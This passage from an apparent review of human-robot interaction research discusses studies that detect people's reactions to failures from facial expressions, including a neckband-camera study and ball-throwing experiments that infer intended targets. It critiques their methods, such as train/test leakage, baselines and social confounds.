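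A better view of the face might help detect small reactions. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) showed 25 people 20 videos of failures and ten without any. Participants wore a neckband with two infrared cameras that filmed the chin and cheeks from below. One program reconstructed the wearer's expression from these images, and another predicted whether the wearer was watching a failure. The neckband gave 65.8% accuracy on people not included in the training data, compared with 60.6% for standard face tracking with a front camera. Always answering "no failure" would have given about 58%.

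After training on 5% of one person's data, the program reached 84.7% accuracy on the rest. This might mean that each person reacts in their own consistent way, and that a short calibration would solve much of the problem. However, the researchers picked the 5% at random, so many of the test samples probably came from within a second or two of a training sample in the same video. The program could have recognised how the person was holding their head during that video without learning anything about their reactions to failure. Training on some videos and testing on others would rule this out.

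### Telling a hit from a miss by the thrower's face

In most of these studies, people watch someone or something else fail. *That was not what I was aiming at!* (Surendran and Wagner, 2022) examines people's reactions to their own mistakes, which is closer to the joystick user's situation. Ten people threw balls at a grid of nine targets four metres away, and the experimenter called out the target before each throw. Of the 1,227 throws, 582 (47%) were mistakes, including 192 that missed the grid.

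Earlier throwing studies had mostly discarded such mistakes, which made the target a person hit the same as the one they intended. Surendran and Wagner instead tried to infer the intended target in three steps:

1. A program estimates which target the ball will hit from the part of its flight that the camera can see.
2. Another program examines one second of the thrower's face, starting a third of a second after the throw, and judges whether they hit what they were aiming at.
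3. If the face suggests a hit, the estimated target is also the intended one. If it suggests a mistake, the program chooses the target that people had most often been aiming at when they hit this one by accident.

A disappointed face rules out only one of the nine targets, so the third step uses past throws to judge which of the others the person was aiming at. In those throws, people who hit the top right corner by mistake had hardly ever been aiming at the bottom left.

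With the front camera, judgements from the face correlated at 0.29 with the truth. If hits and mistakes were equally common and equally well recognised, that would mean about 65% accuracy and a likelihood ratio of 1.8. The full procedure identified the intended target 25% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Much of the difficulty came from the first step, which was right only 34% of the time. A robot that could detect where the ball landed would avoid this difficulty. *Can't hide your disappointment* (Surendran and Wagner, 2021) describes an earlier version that judged correctly in 75% of cases whether people had hit their intended target, and identified that target in 23%.

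Two human observers identified the intended target 33% of the time with the same camera. They judged the thrower's aim from their eyes and posture before the throw, and combined this with their reaction afterwards. The observers were confident that they could recognise a miss, except with a few people who showed no visible reaction, but their judgements had a correlation with the truth of 0.33 from an angled camera and only 0.14 from the front.

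Knowing who was throwing could be more informative than seeing their face. The most accurate thrower made mistakes on 26% of throws and the least accurate on 74%, so the odds of a mistake differed about eightfold between them before anyone had reacted. The program had also trained on other throws by the same people, an advantage a new robot would lack.

Participants may also have reacted partly to communicate with the experimenter. Surendran and Wagner hid the experimenter behind a screen and did not tell participants that the study was about reactions, but people still tended to look towards the experimenter after a throw. Reisenzein and colleagues cite evidence that smiling depends as much on other people's presence as on how a person feels. A thrower may grimace partly to show somebody that they had meant to do better, and might not grimace if only a robot were watching.

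The thrower's disappointment is a sign of what they wanted but poor evidence of what they expected. The least accurate thrower hit the chosen target on only 26% of throws. If they knew this, a miss would carry 0.4 bits of surprise and a hit 1.9 bits. A detector that responded only to surprise would therefore respond more strongly to this person's hits than to their misses, and a robot that took surprise as a sign of error would conclude from a hit that they had been aiming at something else.
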